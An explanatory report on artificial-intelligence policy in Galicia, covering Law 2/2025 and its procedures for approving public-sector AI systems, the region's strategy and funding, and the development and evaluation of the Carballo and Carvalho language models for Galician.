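# AI policy in Galicia: the 2025 law, Galician language models, and A Coruña as host of AESIA and the REAIM summit

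## What Galicia can decide about AI, and how it plans and pays for it

Galicia is a self-governing region in north-west Spain, north of Portugal. It has about 2.7 million inhabitants and its own language, Galician, which shares official status with Spanish. Voters elect a regional parliament, and the regional government, the Xunta de Galicia (the Xunta), sits in Santiago de Compostela. A Statute of Autonomy, a kind of regional constitution, lists what the parliament and the Xunta may decide. The Xunta divides its work among departments called consellerías, and its technology agency, Amtega, manages the administration's digital services and runs its AI policy.

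The Xunta adopted an AI strategy in 2021, and on 25 March 2025 the Galician parliament passed Law 2/2025, on the development and promotion of artificial intelligence. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *O despregamento da intelixencia artificial nas comunidades autónomas*, describes the law as pioneering among Spain's regions. Galicia also funds open language models in Galician and a public supercomputing centre. A Coruña is home to Spain's AI supervisor and hosted an international summit on military AI in February 2026.

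### Who decides what

Most of the rules on AI in Galicia come from elsewhere. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state and sets the requirements for AI systems and models. Its legal basis is the treaty article on the single market, so a company that sells the same software in Vigo and Munich should face the same product rules in both. The principles in Galicia's own law add nothing to the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban, according to the preamble in Lex.gal's consolidated text, *Lei 2/2025, do 2 de abril, para o desenvolvemento e o impulso* (2025).

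The Spanish state supervises AI through its agency AESIA, which checks compliance with the EU AI Act. AESIA is based in A Coruña, but its governing council consists of six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director-general (ESMARTCITY, 2025). The state also writes the basic legislation on administrative procedure and public contracts, to which the regions add detailed rules.

Galicia can still act on AI through its own administration, public purchasing and economic policy. A group of experts from the region's universities argued this in a March 2023 study, which the law's preamble quotes at length. They said the EU's regulation, then a draft, left member states and regions room to reinforce its aims, even before it took effect. Under the Statute, Galicia can organise its own administration, so it could regulate how its public bodies use AI, and perhaps how town councils do.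 Because it can develop the state's law on contracts, it could set general specifications for any AI product that public bodies buy. It can also promote the economy, so it could subsidise AI and make the money conditional on ethical standards.

The study was a joint project of the Xunta and the three Galician universities, so it was hardly neutral on whether the Xunta should have more to regulate. Its legal argument still holds up well, because none of the three powers depends on the EU being slow to act. Its argument for acting early no longer applies now that the EU AI Act is in force. The parliament also took up less than the experts offered. The law binds the regional public sector and applies to other administrations, including town councils, only where it expressly provides for it.

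Of the three powers, purchasing reaches furthest into the private sector. Article 68 requires Amtega, with the Xunta's lawyers and its procurement board, to draw up a catalogue of contract clauses graded by risk. Suppliers would have to keep event logs, allow effective human oversight, explain how the system reached a given result, hand over technical documentation and use the data only for the contract. The contract itself would bind them to these terms, so Galicia would not need to regulate them. But Article 68 sets no date for the catalogue, and the power remains mostly theoretical until Amtega publishes one.

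### The strategy of 2021

The Xunta's cabinet approved the Galician AI Strategy 2030 on 10 June 2021. Xunta de Galicia's *Estratexia Galega de Intelixencia Artificial 2030* (2021) sets out 15 measures along four axes:

- **Galicia as an "intelligent region":** a public-private network of universities, firms and administrations, an ethical and legal framework, and links to international programmes.
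- **Talent and skills:** AI at every stage of education, new degrees, and training for workers and the general public.
- **Strategic adoption:** AI in public services, from health to justice, better use of public data, and help for companies.
- **Research and innovation:** a shared agenda for laboratories, industry and government.

An annex gives twelve targets, all for 2025, although the strategy runs to 2030.

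| Target | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Galician AI network in place | No | Yes |
| Regulatory framework for data processing | No | Yes |
| AI research projects | 258 | Over 20% more |
| Competitive public funding won for AI | €10 million | Over 50% more |
| Teachers with training in AI skills | – | 50% |
| University places in AI degrees | – | 210 |
| Firms using advanced AI-based solutions | – | 25% |
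| ICT firms with AI specialists | – | 20% |
| Administrations using advanced AI-based solutions | – | 50% |
| Software products from the "GobTech" scheme | – | 20% |
| Public services that apply AI | – | 25% |
| Citizens benefiting from those services | – | 25% |

Eight of the twelve targets have no starting value, and the target for GobTech, a scheme for buying from start-ups, is a percentage with no stated base. Still, several of the targets could be checked.

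The strategy puts public investment by the Xunta at more than €330 million for 2021–2030, or roughly €33 million a year and €12 per inhabitant. It claims this is above the EU average per head, but gives neither per-head figure. According to a note, the total is based on information from the departments, the shares of funding that Spain's fiscal authority expected each region to receive, and Galicia's record in competitive EU programmes from 2014 to 2020. The strategy calls the EU's 2021–2027 budget crucial for reaching the sum. The €330 million was therefore an estimate of what the region hoped to raise and spend, a good part of it from the EU, and no parliament had approved it as a budget.

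The strategy uses the input-output tables of the Galician statistics institute to forecast that this spending will create €472 million of wealth. These tables record what each branch of the economy buys from every other. An analyst assigns the planned spending to the branches that would receive it, traces the resulting orders to their suppliers, and adds up the value created along the way. The result measures the activity that the spending supports, not whether the AI is useful. It would be much the same if the money bought other things from the same branches.

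Even on those terms, the published figures are inconsistent. Each euro of public investment should add €0.19 to Galicia's GDP, so €330 million would add about €63 million. Reaching €472 million would require almost €2.5 billion of investment. The tax estimate, by contrast, is too low for the stated rate. At €0.80 of VAT and income tax per euro, the return should be €264 million, but the figure in the strategy is €36 million. The totals and rates may refer to different amounts of investment, but the document does not show the calculation. The law's preamble nonetheless repeats the claim that the strategy will generate €472 million.

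### From strategy to project

Law 2/2025 gives this kind of planning a firmer basis, at least in principle, through three levels of instruments. The first is a Galician AI strategy, which Amtega drafts after public participation and the cabinet approves. The second is a set of sectoral programmes, one for each field, which the departments propose with Amtega's help. The third is individual projects, each of which must have a defined problem, a specified system, a data plan, a decision on whether to build or buy, and an estimate of the staff and money required.

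A department that wants software to spot forest fires, for example, should first have a sectoral programme that describes the state of AI in forestry, the resources available, the funding and the indicators of success. The project then has to fit both that programme and the strategy before it goes to Amtega for approval.

The list of compulsory contents in the law's text on Lex.gal is the most useful part for judging results. A strategy must state its funding, its indicators and how it will publish them, and report how far earlier strategies met their goals. It normally lasts five years, though the Xunta de Galicia may shorten that period if it gives reasons. The ten-year strategy of 2021 would not qualify under these rules. According to the preamble, existing plans are to be revised to comply, but the Xunta still listed the 2021 strategy among Amtega's plans in its summary of the agency's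 activity for 2025, alongside the newer Galician AI Programme 2026–2028.

### The programme for 2026–2028

The Xunta de Galicia's *Programa Galego de Intelixencia Artificial 2026* (2025) keeps the four axes but changes the emphasis. According to the programme, the first years went into building an operational, technological and legal framework, and the task now is to speed up adoption by companies, citizens and the Xunta itself. Of its 64 measures, 39 fall under strategic adoption, 14 under research and innovation, six under skills, and five under governance and the wider AI sector.

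Within adoption, 27 measures cover specific fields of government, including fire prevention, fisheries, housing, tax, cancer screening and the handling of farm subsidies. Seven more would serve every department. They include virtual assistants for the public, help with drafting tenders, and tools that sort appeals and match them with possible replies. The programme also includes plans for a shared data and AI platform with a language model in Galician. The planned governance measures include creating the bodies and registers that the new law requires and studying AI's economic, social and ethical impact.

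The programme has no budget or indicators. This matters because the law's article on sectoral programmes requires both, and the programme cites that article as one of its reasons for existing. The law does not provide for umbrella documents, and the programme describes itself as already integrating the departments' planning. Both points weaken any argument the Xunta might make that this is an umbrella document and that the departments' own programmes will include the figures. The programme also shows signs of haste. Its cover still has a drafting note in Spanish about things that have changed since the text was written, and some headings give the years as 2025–2027.

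The programme doesn't give much information about past results either. It mentions a January 2023 report on adapting the strategy and a 2024 review of how far the Xunta had carried out the measures, but it includes the results of neither. Nor does it give a figure for how much of the €330 million has been spent. Its chronology shows that two of the twelve targets for 2025 have been met: the AI network, launched in 2022 as galicIA, and the regulatory framework, if the law counts as one. It lists about a dozen public-service projects, including a breast-cancer screening pilot and a tool that matches jobseekers with vacancies, but doesn't give the share of all services they represent.

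Grants to companies are easier to trace. The main AI scheme, IA360, supports the development of AI products, their introduction in firms, and training. Under the 2025 terms in *IG408M*, published by Igape, the Xunta's economic promotion institute, grants cover 70% of training costs for small firms, 60% for medium-sized ones and 50% for large ones, up to €60,000. Xunta de Galicia's *The Xunta is allocating 15 million euros to boost the innovation* announces awards to more than 500 companies, an average of under €30,000 each, but the €15 million spans three schemes, and only IA360 is specifically about AI. The more than €400 million in Xunta de Galicia's *Rueda announces Galicia's first business innovation strategy* should not be added to the AI budget either, because it covers business innovation of every kind from 2026 to 2028.

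### Who advises the Xunta

The Xunta first got outside advice through the galicIA network, whose monitoring commission approved a committee of experts on ethical and reliable AI in May 2023 (ESMARTCITY, 2023). An expert commission later helped to prepare the law, which now provides for two bodies.

The Galician AI Council is the permanent body, and the law lists 22 voting members, all unpaid. Ten hold posts in the Xunta or its agencies, in fields such as health technology, industry and language policy, and another runs the supercomputing centre, CESGA. The remaining eleven represent the three public universities, the technology centres, the ICT industry cluster, two professional colleges of computer engineers, the employers' confederation, the social economy, language-promotion groups and disabled people's organisations. Trade unions, consumer groups and town councils have no seat.

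The Council may comment on the strategy and programmes, propose improvements and answer Amtega's questions, but it cannot block anything. Its chair, the head of Amtega, is also the main recipient of its advice, because the agency drafts the strategy and its head personally approves every AI project. This may speed up communication, but it makes the Council poorly placed to criticise Amtega's work.

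The second body, a strategic commission, is optional. The head of Amtega may convene it for projects he or she considers strategic because of their risk, impact or complexity, and may appoint officials and academic experts to it. He or she must take the commission's assessment into account but makes the final decision. The article on the commission does not require its conclusions to be published.

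It is unclear whether either body has met. AMTEGA's *Memoria 2025* lists the creation of the Council among the year's achievements, but the law created the Council, so this does not show that it has met. Dated minutes or a published opinion on the 2026–2028 programme would be better evidence.

### Are Galician firms ahead?

The Xunta's preferred sign of success is business adoption. The law's preamble, citing Spain's National Statistics Institute (INE), reports that 10.2% of firms with ten or more workers in Galicia use AI, 1.9 percentage points above the Spanish average, which implies a national figure of 8.3%. The gap is larger among firms with fewer than ten workers, at 7.6% in Galicia against 3.5% in Spain.

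The programme gives a slightly higher figure, over 11% of firms, from the 2023 edition of a report by the region's own digital observatory. It also lists 9.8% of the firms that use AI as being in industry, 14.2% in services and 1.1% in construction. These shares add up to only about 25%, so the labels are wrong. The percentages make sense only as the rate of AI use within each sector.

Both headline figures predate the end of 2025, the deadline for the strategy's 25% target. They put Galicia ahead of Spain in AI use but less than halfway to that target. AI use has been changing too fast for either figure to reflect the current level, so only INE's survey for 2025 or later can show whether Galicia reached the target and whether it kept its lead.

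A lead of 1.9 points is also weak evidence about policy. A regional estimate comes from a sample, and the preamble gives no margin of error. A firm that uses one transcription tool counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production line. The mix of industries also affects the figure, as the gap between services and construction shows. The most common type of AI among Galician users, at 47%, was software that generates written or spoken language, which a company can often subscribe to without government help.

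The strategy's baseline does not help either, because it rests on a survey of ten large companies and includes results such as 73% and 47%, which cannot come from a simple count of ten answers. To learn whether the grants made a difference, Igape could compare the companies that won IA360 money with applicants that narrowly missed it, and check a year or two later which were still using AI and how it had affected their output.

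## Getting an AI system approved under the 2025 law

Law 2/2025 applies to the Xunta's departments and the agencies, companies and foundations that make up the regional public sector. It covers private firms only in their dealings with the regional administration, for example when they supply a system or apply for a grant. Systems that public bodies develop purely for scientific research are exempt. Tahirí Moreno reads the law as filling gaps in the EU AI Act, since it governs how the regional public sector uses AI rather than AI as a product.

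The Galician parliament asked the Xunta in April 2023 for rules on AI in the regional administration. The People's Party, which governs Galicia, holds 40 of the 75 seats, so the Xunta did not need opposition votes for its bill. Parliament passed the bill on 25 March 2025, and the Xunta's president, Alfonso Rueda, signed it on 2 April. The region's gazette, Diario Oficial de Galicia (2025), published the law on 4 April, and it took effect twenty days later.

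An invented case shows how the procedure works. The Xunta's industry department gives grants to small firms that replace old equipment with machines that use less energy. It receives 2,000 applications a year, has money for 400 and wants to use AI to rank all of the applications. Of the 100 points available, 60 depend on figures in the application form, such as energy saved per euro. The other 40 depend on the quality of a written business plan. One applicant is a company that runs a bakery in Ourense.

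### The project report and the decision

The head of the unit that wants the system starts the project together with a technology lead whom Amtega designates for the department. They write a project report, and Article 41 lists what it must contain. They must define the problem, the system and the data, set specific goals, explain why the problem needs AI, and weigh the benefits against the risks and the cost of keeping the system running. They must also describe the initial security measures and the likely organisational, economic, social and environmental effects, show how the project fits the Xunta's plans, and flag any sensitive personal information in the data, such as health records.

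The duty to justify AI could change the project. Ordinary software can rank firms by energy saved per euro, which is a simple division. The department has a case for using AI only on the business plans, which take staff weeks to read and are the hardest part to score fairly.

The two officials send the report to the AI Office, a unit within Amtega. If EU law prohibits the system, the Office closes the file. Otherwise it has one month to propose approval, or it can return the report with a note on what to correct. The head of Amtega decides within two months of the report's registration. If the deadline passes without a decision, the law treats the project as refused.

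Spanish administrative law often treats silence as consent when a citizen asks for something. Here silence counts as refusal, which makes sense because otherwise a system that nobody had examined could go ahead just because an office was busy. The drawback is that a project can be rejected without anyone giving a reason. Article 42 also has no rule on whether the time limit pauses while the department corrects its report.

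A bigger weakness is that the whole review takes place within Amtega, so nobody outside the agency has to agree before a system goes ahead. Amtega designates the technology lead who helps to write the report, runs the Office that examines it, and makes the final decision. The optional strategic commission can only advise. This arrangement has a practical defence, since few people in a regional administration can judge an AI system, and a single agency can stop several departments from buying the same tool. Avoiding unnecessary administrative burdens is also one of the aims given in the law's preamble.

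### What the software may decide

The department must also settle how much of the decision to leave to the software. The simplest choice is to use it for advice, so that the software proposes a ranking and the official with the power to award the grants reviews and signs it. Under Article 12 of the law (current text on Lex.gal), the proposal is not a decision until that official validates it. The department must also guard against bias by the official.

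The law sets no test for what counts as validation. An official may be tempted to sign a list of 2,000 names after opening only a few files. The department could make the check more meaningful by having staff score a random sample of business plans before they see the software's scores.

The software can also issue an automated administrative act, which is an official decision or step with no public employee directly involved. Article 12 generally allows this only for acts that need no subjective assessment or legal interpretation. In the grant case, the software could calculate the 60 points that depend on figures. Lawyers in Spain call this kind of power "regulated", meaning that the rules leave only one correct answer once the facts are clear.

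The business plans are harder, because judging their quality involves discretion. Article 50 allows software to exercise a discretionary power in exceptional cases, if its design has already used up the margin for discretion. Article 12 adds two conditions:

- **Instructions:** the department must first approve instructions that define, in detail and without ambiguity, the ordinary cases that the software will handle.
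- **Design:** Amtega must prepare a design that follows those instructions, does not let the system change its behaviour unsupervised, and gives people a simple explanation that they can use to challenge the result.

For example, the instructions could give a plan 20 points if it includes an energy audit by a qualified engineer, 10 if it includes only a supplier's estimate, and none if it has neither. Officials would then exercise their discretion in writing the scale, and the software would only check which case applied. A plan that fitted none of the descriptions should go to a person, because the instructions cover only ordinary cases.

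These conditions suit written rules much better than machine learning. A model the department trained on past scores would infer its criteria from those examples, and no official would have settled them beforehand. The law does not explicitly exclude such models, so whether they qualify depends largely on how strictly Amtega applies the requirement that instructions be unambiguous. On a strict reading, a language model that gives each plan a mark for "quality" could advise an official but not decide alone.

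A person must always validate the system's output and make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical or psychosocial integrity. A refused grant looks reversible because the bakery can appeal, but less so if the department has paid out the whole budget by the time the bakery wins. The law doesn't define "hard to reverse", so a cautious department would keep a person in charge of the final list.

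### Design, testing and the public inventory

After approval, the technology lead designs the system with the Office's help. The design must cover the data, the algorithms and models, the architecture, the user interface and the measures to reduce risk. For automated acts, Spain's Law 40/2015 also requires the administration to name in advance the bodies that will specify, supervise and, where appropriate, audit the system, and the body that will answer for its decisions in an appeal. A product the department buys must meet the same specifications as one Amtega builds.

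A data management plan sets out which data the project will use, how good they are, whether others may have access to them, and what happens to them when the project ends. It also covers anonymisation where needed.

Under Article 46, the technology lead next trains and validates the system, and the department then tests whether it performs as expected. This division is sensible because the department knows what a good ranking looks like. But the article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't prescribe a test for discrimination, although Article 10 requires the administration to mitigate discriminatory results.

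This could matter a great deal in the grant case. Suppose past assessors gave higher marks to firms that could afford a consultant to write their plan. A model trained on those marks would learn to give polished prose higher scores, and a test against the same marks would show high accuracy. To find the problem, the department would need to have new assessors score a set of plans without knowing who wrote them, then compare the results for small and large applicants.

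Once the system is running, the department and the technology lead must keep evaluating its performance and risks, under the Office's supervision. Amtega must also write a guide to these evaluations and a protocol for failures that provides for immediate human review.

Article 35 requires the regional public sector to keep a public inventory of every AI system it designs or uses, from design to deactivation. Amtega must publish the basic facts on its website, including the system's purpose, its results, who is responsible for it and whom it affects. Anyone may also consult the data on how it works and performs, unless the system's effectiveness, its security or intellectual property rights prevent this. The bakery's owner should therefore be able to find out that AI ranks the grants, but perhaps not how often it makes mistakes. Article 8 may help, because it also requires the administration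 to publish each system's accuracy parameters and risk level on its transparency portal, and to state whether the output directly decides the case.

Amtega must also add older systems to the inventory, but the law sets no deadline for this, or for the Office, the guides or the failure protocol. The Xunta's 2026–2028 programme still listed creating the law's bodies and registers as work to do. The inventory is the easiest of these to check. A complete one would have to include, for example, the Xunta's job-matching tool.

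### What an applicant can demand

Suppose the bakery comes 412th and gets no grant. Its owner has a right to know that AI took part in the decision, what kind of data it used and where the data came from, how the system works in general, and how much of the decision came from the software and how much from staff. The owner can also ask for an explanation of this result, including the weight of each criterion.

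If the decision has legal effects or affects the company in a similarly significant way, the owner can require a public employee to take part in it. The owner can also ask for a review on the grounds that the system is unreliable, arbitrary or discriminatory. An association can exercise these rights collectively, which would help if many small firms suspected the same fault.

The Galician law counts companies among the "citizens" who hold these rights, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions only when they are about individuals. The right to a review also covers predictions and recommendations, so the department could not avoid it simply by having an official sign the list. If the system causes damage, Article 15 makes the administration liable for full compensation, however autonomous the software was. The administration can then try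 to recover the money from the supplier.

The owner can also complain to the department's AI commissioner before making a formal appeal. The commissioner has two months to tell the owner whether the department will act. But under Spain's general law on administrative procedure, an applicant normally has only one month to file an administrative appeal against an express decision. Article 36 of the Galician law does not suspend that period, so an owner who waits for the commissioner's answer could lose the right to appeal. Appealing on time is safer, and the body that receives the appeal must ask the commissioner for a report anyway.

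### How strong the safeguards are

The law gave the commissioners' work to the data protection officers whom public bodies already have, rather than creating new posts. This makes sense because these officers know the administration's data, many of the complaints will concern personal information, and the GDPR protects the officers from instructions and from dismissal for doing their job.

But the new role is much wider. Article 36 requires the commissioner to know about technology, law, ethics, security standards and automated decisions, and to supervise systems from design to use. The law provides for training, which Amtega will help give, but not for more staff. The commissioner can advise, warn and receive complaints, but has no express power to suspend a system. The GDPR also bars data protection officers from other tasks that create a conflict of interest. An officer who helped shape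 the ranking system and then had to report on the bakery's appeal could easily have such a conflict.

Article 21 is a more general limit, requiring the administration's duties to be interpreted reasonably in light of the available technology and budget. Some flexibility is fair, because no department can explain a result better than current methods allow. The budget is a weaker excuse, since the department chooses whether to use AI at all. If it cannot afford to test and explain the ranking, it can keep reading the plans by hand. Under Article 24, technical or budgetary limits can never justify conditions that lead to discrimination, which at least rules out the worst use of this flexibility.

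The law also sets no fines, which is defensible because a fine on a Xunta department would mostly move public money from one account to another. The EU AI Act leaves each member state to decide how far its fines apply to public authorities. A more serious omission is that no article cancels a decision that came from an unapproved or unregistered system. The bakery would have to persuade a court that general administrative law made the decision invalid. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on applicants who know that AI was involved and are willing to challenge the decision.

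### The amendment of December 2025

The parliament amended the law less than nine months after passing it, through a law that accompanied the 2026 budget and also dealt with hunting licences, bingo and wind farms. Lex.gal's *Lei 2/2025, do 2 de abril* (2025) has the earlier wording, which was in force until 23 December.

| Article | Original text | Text since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (purpose) | A "framework" for AI in the public sector | An "organisational framework", with public services expressly included |
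| 4 (definitions) | No reference to the EU AI Act in four technical terms, such as "training data" | An express reference to the EU AI Act in all four, with some new wording |
| 16 (impact) | An "evaluation" of a system's impact | An "analysis" of its impact |
| 18 (precaution) | A duty to consider giving up a system if the "evaluation" shows grave harm | The same duty, based on the "analysis" |
| 22 (rights) | Respect for rights under Galician, Spanish and EU law | The same, with special mention of the EU Charter's right to good administration |
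| 41 (project report) | An assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | The Article 16 analysis of organisational, economic, social and environmental impact |

The preamble to the amending law, *Ley 5/2025, de 23 de diciembre, de medidas fiscales y administrativas* (BOE, 2025), describes the changes as small points of terminology and technical detail that increase legal certainty, and also mentions a new seat for disabled people's organisations on the advisory council. That description fits most of the changes in the table, but the change to Article 41 is substantive.

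Under the original text, the department would have had to assess how its ranking system affected fundamental rights, whatever the level of risk. Galician law no longer requires this. The EU AI Act provides for such an assessment, but only for high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential public assistance. A system that ranks families for housing aid could well fall into that category, while one that ranks companies for equipment grants probably does not. The Article 16 analysis covers "social" impact, which could include discrimination, but it doesn't mention fundamental rights.

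The Xunta could argue that the original rule was excessive, because it would have required a rights assessment even for a chatbot that gives office opening hours, but the amending law's preamble does not make this argument. The AI law's own preamble still highlights the rights assessment as part of every project report, so it no longer matches the amended rule.

The amending law's preamble does not indicate any dispute with the central government over AI. It attributes two other changes, on trial periods for temporary civil servants and on property registers, to an agreement with the central government. That agreement concerns a different Galician law, Law 5/2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *Conflictividad entre el Estado y las Comunidades Autónomas*, 2025).

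### Measures to promote AI

Title V, the last part of Law 2/2025, is meant to help the AI sector grow. Its most immediate effect is on planning and industrial policy. AI projects now count as part of a strategic sector, which helps them qualify for special treatment as strategic industrial projects. The Xunta may also give extra points in energy-related grant competitions to projects that use AI to become more efficient.

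Other articles provide for programmes for start-ups, a service that tracks new technology for companies, a map of Galicia's AI sector and a public fund to invest in firms that develop AI there. The Xunta is also to promote tax breaks for AI companies and their investors, support access to public supercomputing, and train public employees, workers and the general public. It may set up controlled test environments for researchers and firms.

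Most of these articles commit the Xunta to "promote" or "support" something, which makes it hard to show that it has failed. The investment fund is more concrete, because people can check whether it exists and holds shares in companies. But the law doesn't specify the fund's size or when it must be created, so the Xunta could delay it for years without missing a deadline.

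## Building language models in Galician, and the computers to train them

Several tools in the Xunta's programme, such as virtual assistants for the public, need software that writes good Galician. A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, few of which are in Galician. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 181 billion words of English and about 6 million of Galician, according to *CorpusNÓS*, by de-Dios-Flores, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues.

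The shortage also affects projects that focus on the region's languages. *XDoGE* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for Iberian languages whose developers had only about 213 million tokens of Galician, the least of any language in their set. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a token is a word or part of a word.) The shortage affects how well models write Galician. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties* (Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, often slips into Spanish or English when writing Galician.

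### Proxecto Nós and its funders

Proxecto Nós is the University of Santiago de Compostela's project to make open language technology for Galician. Two of the university's centres run it: CiTIUS, which builds the models, and the Instituto da Lingua Galega, which specialises in the language. CiTIUS's *O Proxecto Nós presenta no Parlamento Europeo unha ferramenta pioneira* (2026) describes the project as a strategic initiative that the Xunta entrusted to the university.

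The Xunta funded the project through agreements signed in 2021 and 2022, but much of the money has come from the Spanish government and the EU. The project joined ILENIA, a Spanish programme for the country's official languages, in which other teams work on Catalan, Valencian and Basque. It then moved on to ALIA, the Spanish government's programme for public AI models. The government had put €3.4 million into the ALIA work at CiTIUS by April 2026, when the secretary of state for AI promised to continue it and asked the Xunta to contribute (Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026)).

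The funding notes on the newest models list ILENIA, ALIA and Portugal's science foundation, but not the Xunta. The Xunta still helps fund CiTIUS as a research centre, but the models are only partly a result of Galician policy.

### Collecting two billion words

The project's first big task was to gather text. CorpusNÓS has 2.1 billion words in 9.7 million documents, and its compilers believe it is the largest open collection of Galician text.

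| Source | Million words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | 1,384 | 65% |
| Official gazettes and parliamentary records* | 246 | 12% |
| Press and blogs from public sources | 153 | 7% |
| Subtitles, talks and other translation data | 134 | 6% |
| Press archives and television news* | 124 | 6% |
| Encyclopedias (partly donated) | 62 | 3% |
| Websites of public and cultural bodies* | 16 | 1% |
| Books and research articles* | 10 | under 1% |

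*Donated by the owners under a legal agreement.

The donated texts make up 19% of the total and are the best written, because journalists, translators and civil servants produced them. But about 61% of the donated words come from official gazettes and parliament, so a model trained on them gets a lot of administrative Galician. The donations include no books originally written in Galician, since all 104 are translations.

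Most of the corpus has a licence that allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. Material that others had already published keeps its original terms, which for the TED talk transcripts, for example, exclude commercial use. A company would need to check the licence of each file, which is feasible because the corpus has a separate file for every source.

Cleaning mattered most for the web pages. The team repaired broken characters, then used a simple model of Galician word pairs to score how unusual each document was. Computer code and menus get high scores because their words rarely appear together in normal prose. After three people read samples, the team deleted everything above a score of 2,500. Another program removed pages that were mostly in Spanish, which are common on bilingual websites. Finally, the team deleted exact duplicates from the web crawls.

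Some errors remained in the corpus. In *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician*, Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) asked six linguists to mark errors in human-written passages from it. The linguists found errors of form in 27% of the passages. Most were punctuation mistakes, such as stray spaces, and none were grammar or spelling errors, but the models copied these errors of form.

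### Starting from an existing model

Two billion words is less than the 3.3 billion used to train BERT, a much simpler English model from 2018. The team therefore chose continual pretraining, which means taking a model already trained on other languages and training it further on Galician. The model keeps what it has learned about grammar and the world, so it needs much less new text.

For the first models, the team began by replacing the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer made for other languages breaks Galician words into many small fragments, so the team built a new one with 50,257 Galician tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. The team kept the lists for tokens that were also in the old vocabulary and started every other token from the average of the old lists. Ordinary training on CorpusNÓS then adjusted all the lists.

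This produced two models called Carballo in 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters. Both started from models that a Catalan project had already adapted to Catalan, Spanish and English. CiTIUS's *‘Carballo’, the first large-scale language model in history for Galician* presented one of them as a historic first, although Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Conversations in Galician*, had already tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in Galician, using 52,000 sample instructions and responses. Carballo's novelty was that it was trained on a huge body of Galician text.

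The linguists also judged how the two models continued 60 passages. One made errors of form in 41% of its continuations and the other in 22%, a lower rate than in the human texts. Both drifted off topic or lost coherence in 28%, compared with 9% for the human writers. On standard tests, the models did little better than guessing. In reading comprehension, they scored 23% and 27%, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%.

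### Adding Portuguese

The names Carballo and Carvalho are the Galician and Portuguese spellings of the same word, "oak". Both languages descend from medieval Galician-Portuguese and still have very similar grammar. Far more text exists in Portuguese, so a model trained on it might learn patterns that carry over to Galician.

The choice touches on an old dispute over whether Galician is a form of Portuguese. One movement in Galicia says it is and wants to bring its spelling closer to Portuguese. The Xunta and the Royal Galician Academy treat Galician as a separate language, and its official spelling follows Spanish conventions more closely. The Carvalho researchers call the two "varieties" of one language system, a view their regional funder doesn't share. The practical risk in training is that the model mixes the two spellings.

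The University of Évora in Portugal joined the team for the first Carvalho, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2024. *A Galician-Portuguese Generative Model*, by Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues, describes how they trained it on more than 6 billion words, about half in Galician and half in Portuguese. The Galician half combined CorpusNÓS with 843 million words from the Spanish national library's web archive, and the Portuguese half came from Portugal's web archive.

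The researchers' main test, CALAME, gives a model short texts with the last word missing and measures how often it supplies the right word. They converted the Portuguese original into Galician almost word for word with a rule-based translator.

| Model | Galician | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Carvalho 1.3B | 39.7% | 45.5% |
| GlorIA 1.3B (Portuguese) | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| Gervásio 7B (Portuguese) | 26.5% | 43.4% |
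| mGPT 1.3B (61 languages) | 26.4% | 42.5% |
| Bloom 1.1B (46 languages) | 26.2% | 45.6% |
| Carvalho's starting model | 17.7% | 16.7% |

Carvalho easily outperformed the other models in Galician, but none of them had been trained on a significant amount of Galician. The comparison left out Carballo, the only model that could have shown whether adding Portuguese to the training data helped. On four more tests, all in Portuguese, Carvalho did about as well as other models of its size, but worse than the much larger Gervásio on three.

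### The 8-billion-parameter models

In 2025 the team moved to a stronger starting point, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages* (Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first found that training on more text could make the model worse. One version, trained on almost 16 billion tokens in five languages, wrote better Galician but lost much of its ability to answer questions. Its score in Galician reading comprehension fell to 32%, from 81% for the original Llama.

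Another version used about 350 million tokens of cleaner text, plus 5.5 million tokens of worked examples, such as questions with their answers. It scored 56%, still well below the original, but it showed that a small set of examples could prevent much of the forgetting.

The main Carvalho model, Llama-Carvalho-PT-GL, follows this recipe. It trained on 540 million tokens of plain text, of which 232 million were Galician and 250 million Portuguese, plus 72 million tokens of worked examples. The team compared it with a Galician-centred version, the original Llama and Salamandra, a model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that covers 35 European languages. These are some of the Galician results:

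| Test | Guessing | Llama 3.1 8B | Salamandra 7B | Carvalho, Galician | Carvalho, Galician and Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 80.7% | 37.4% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Science questions | 25% | 31.6% | 33.2% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| Choosing a story's ending | 50% | 68.0% | 73.6% | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 50% | 66.7% | 60.3% | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Spotting bad grammar | 50% | 58.8% | 53.3% | 57.6% | 59.9% |

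Rodríguez and colleagues conclude from such results that training on both varieties works better than separating them. But the combined model was also trained on 72.2 million tokens of worked examples, about two and a half times the Galician model's 28.5 million. The extra examples alone might explain its lead, since examples had made a large difference in the earlier experiment. A fair test would give both models the same examples and change only the share of Portuguese.

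The stronger evidence for Carvalho is the quality of its writing. Human reviewers read 100 Galician texts from each model and found far fewer errors of form in Carvalho's than in the original Llama's. The two were much closer on content, which makes sense because Llama could already write coherent text and was mainly weak in Galician. Only one person reviewed each text, so the study can't show whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

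Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these readers. In the earlier study, Rodríguez and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements on summaries, mathematics and factual questions, and found a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, each of the study's four reviewers judged a different model, so a strict reviewer could make a good model look bad. Using another AI as the judge, as *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) did for Galician, is cheaper but assumes that the judge knows Galician well.

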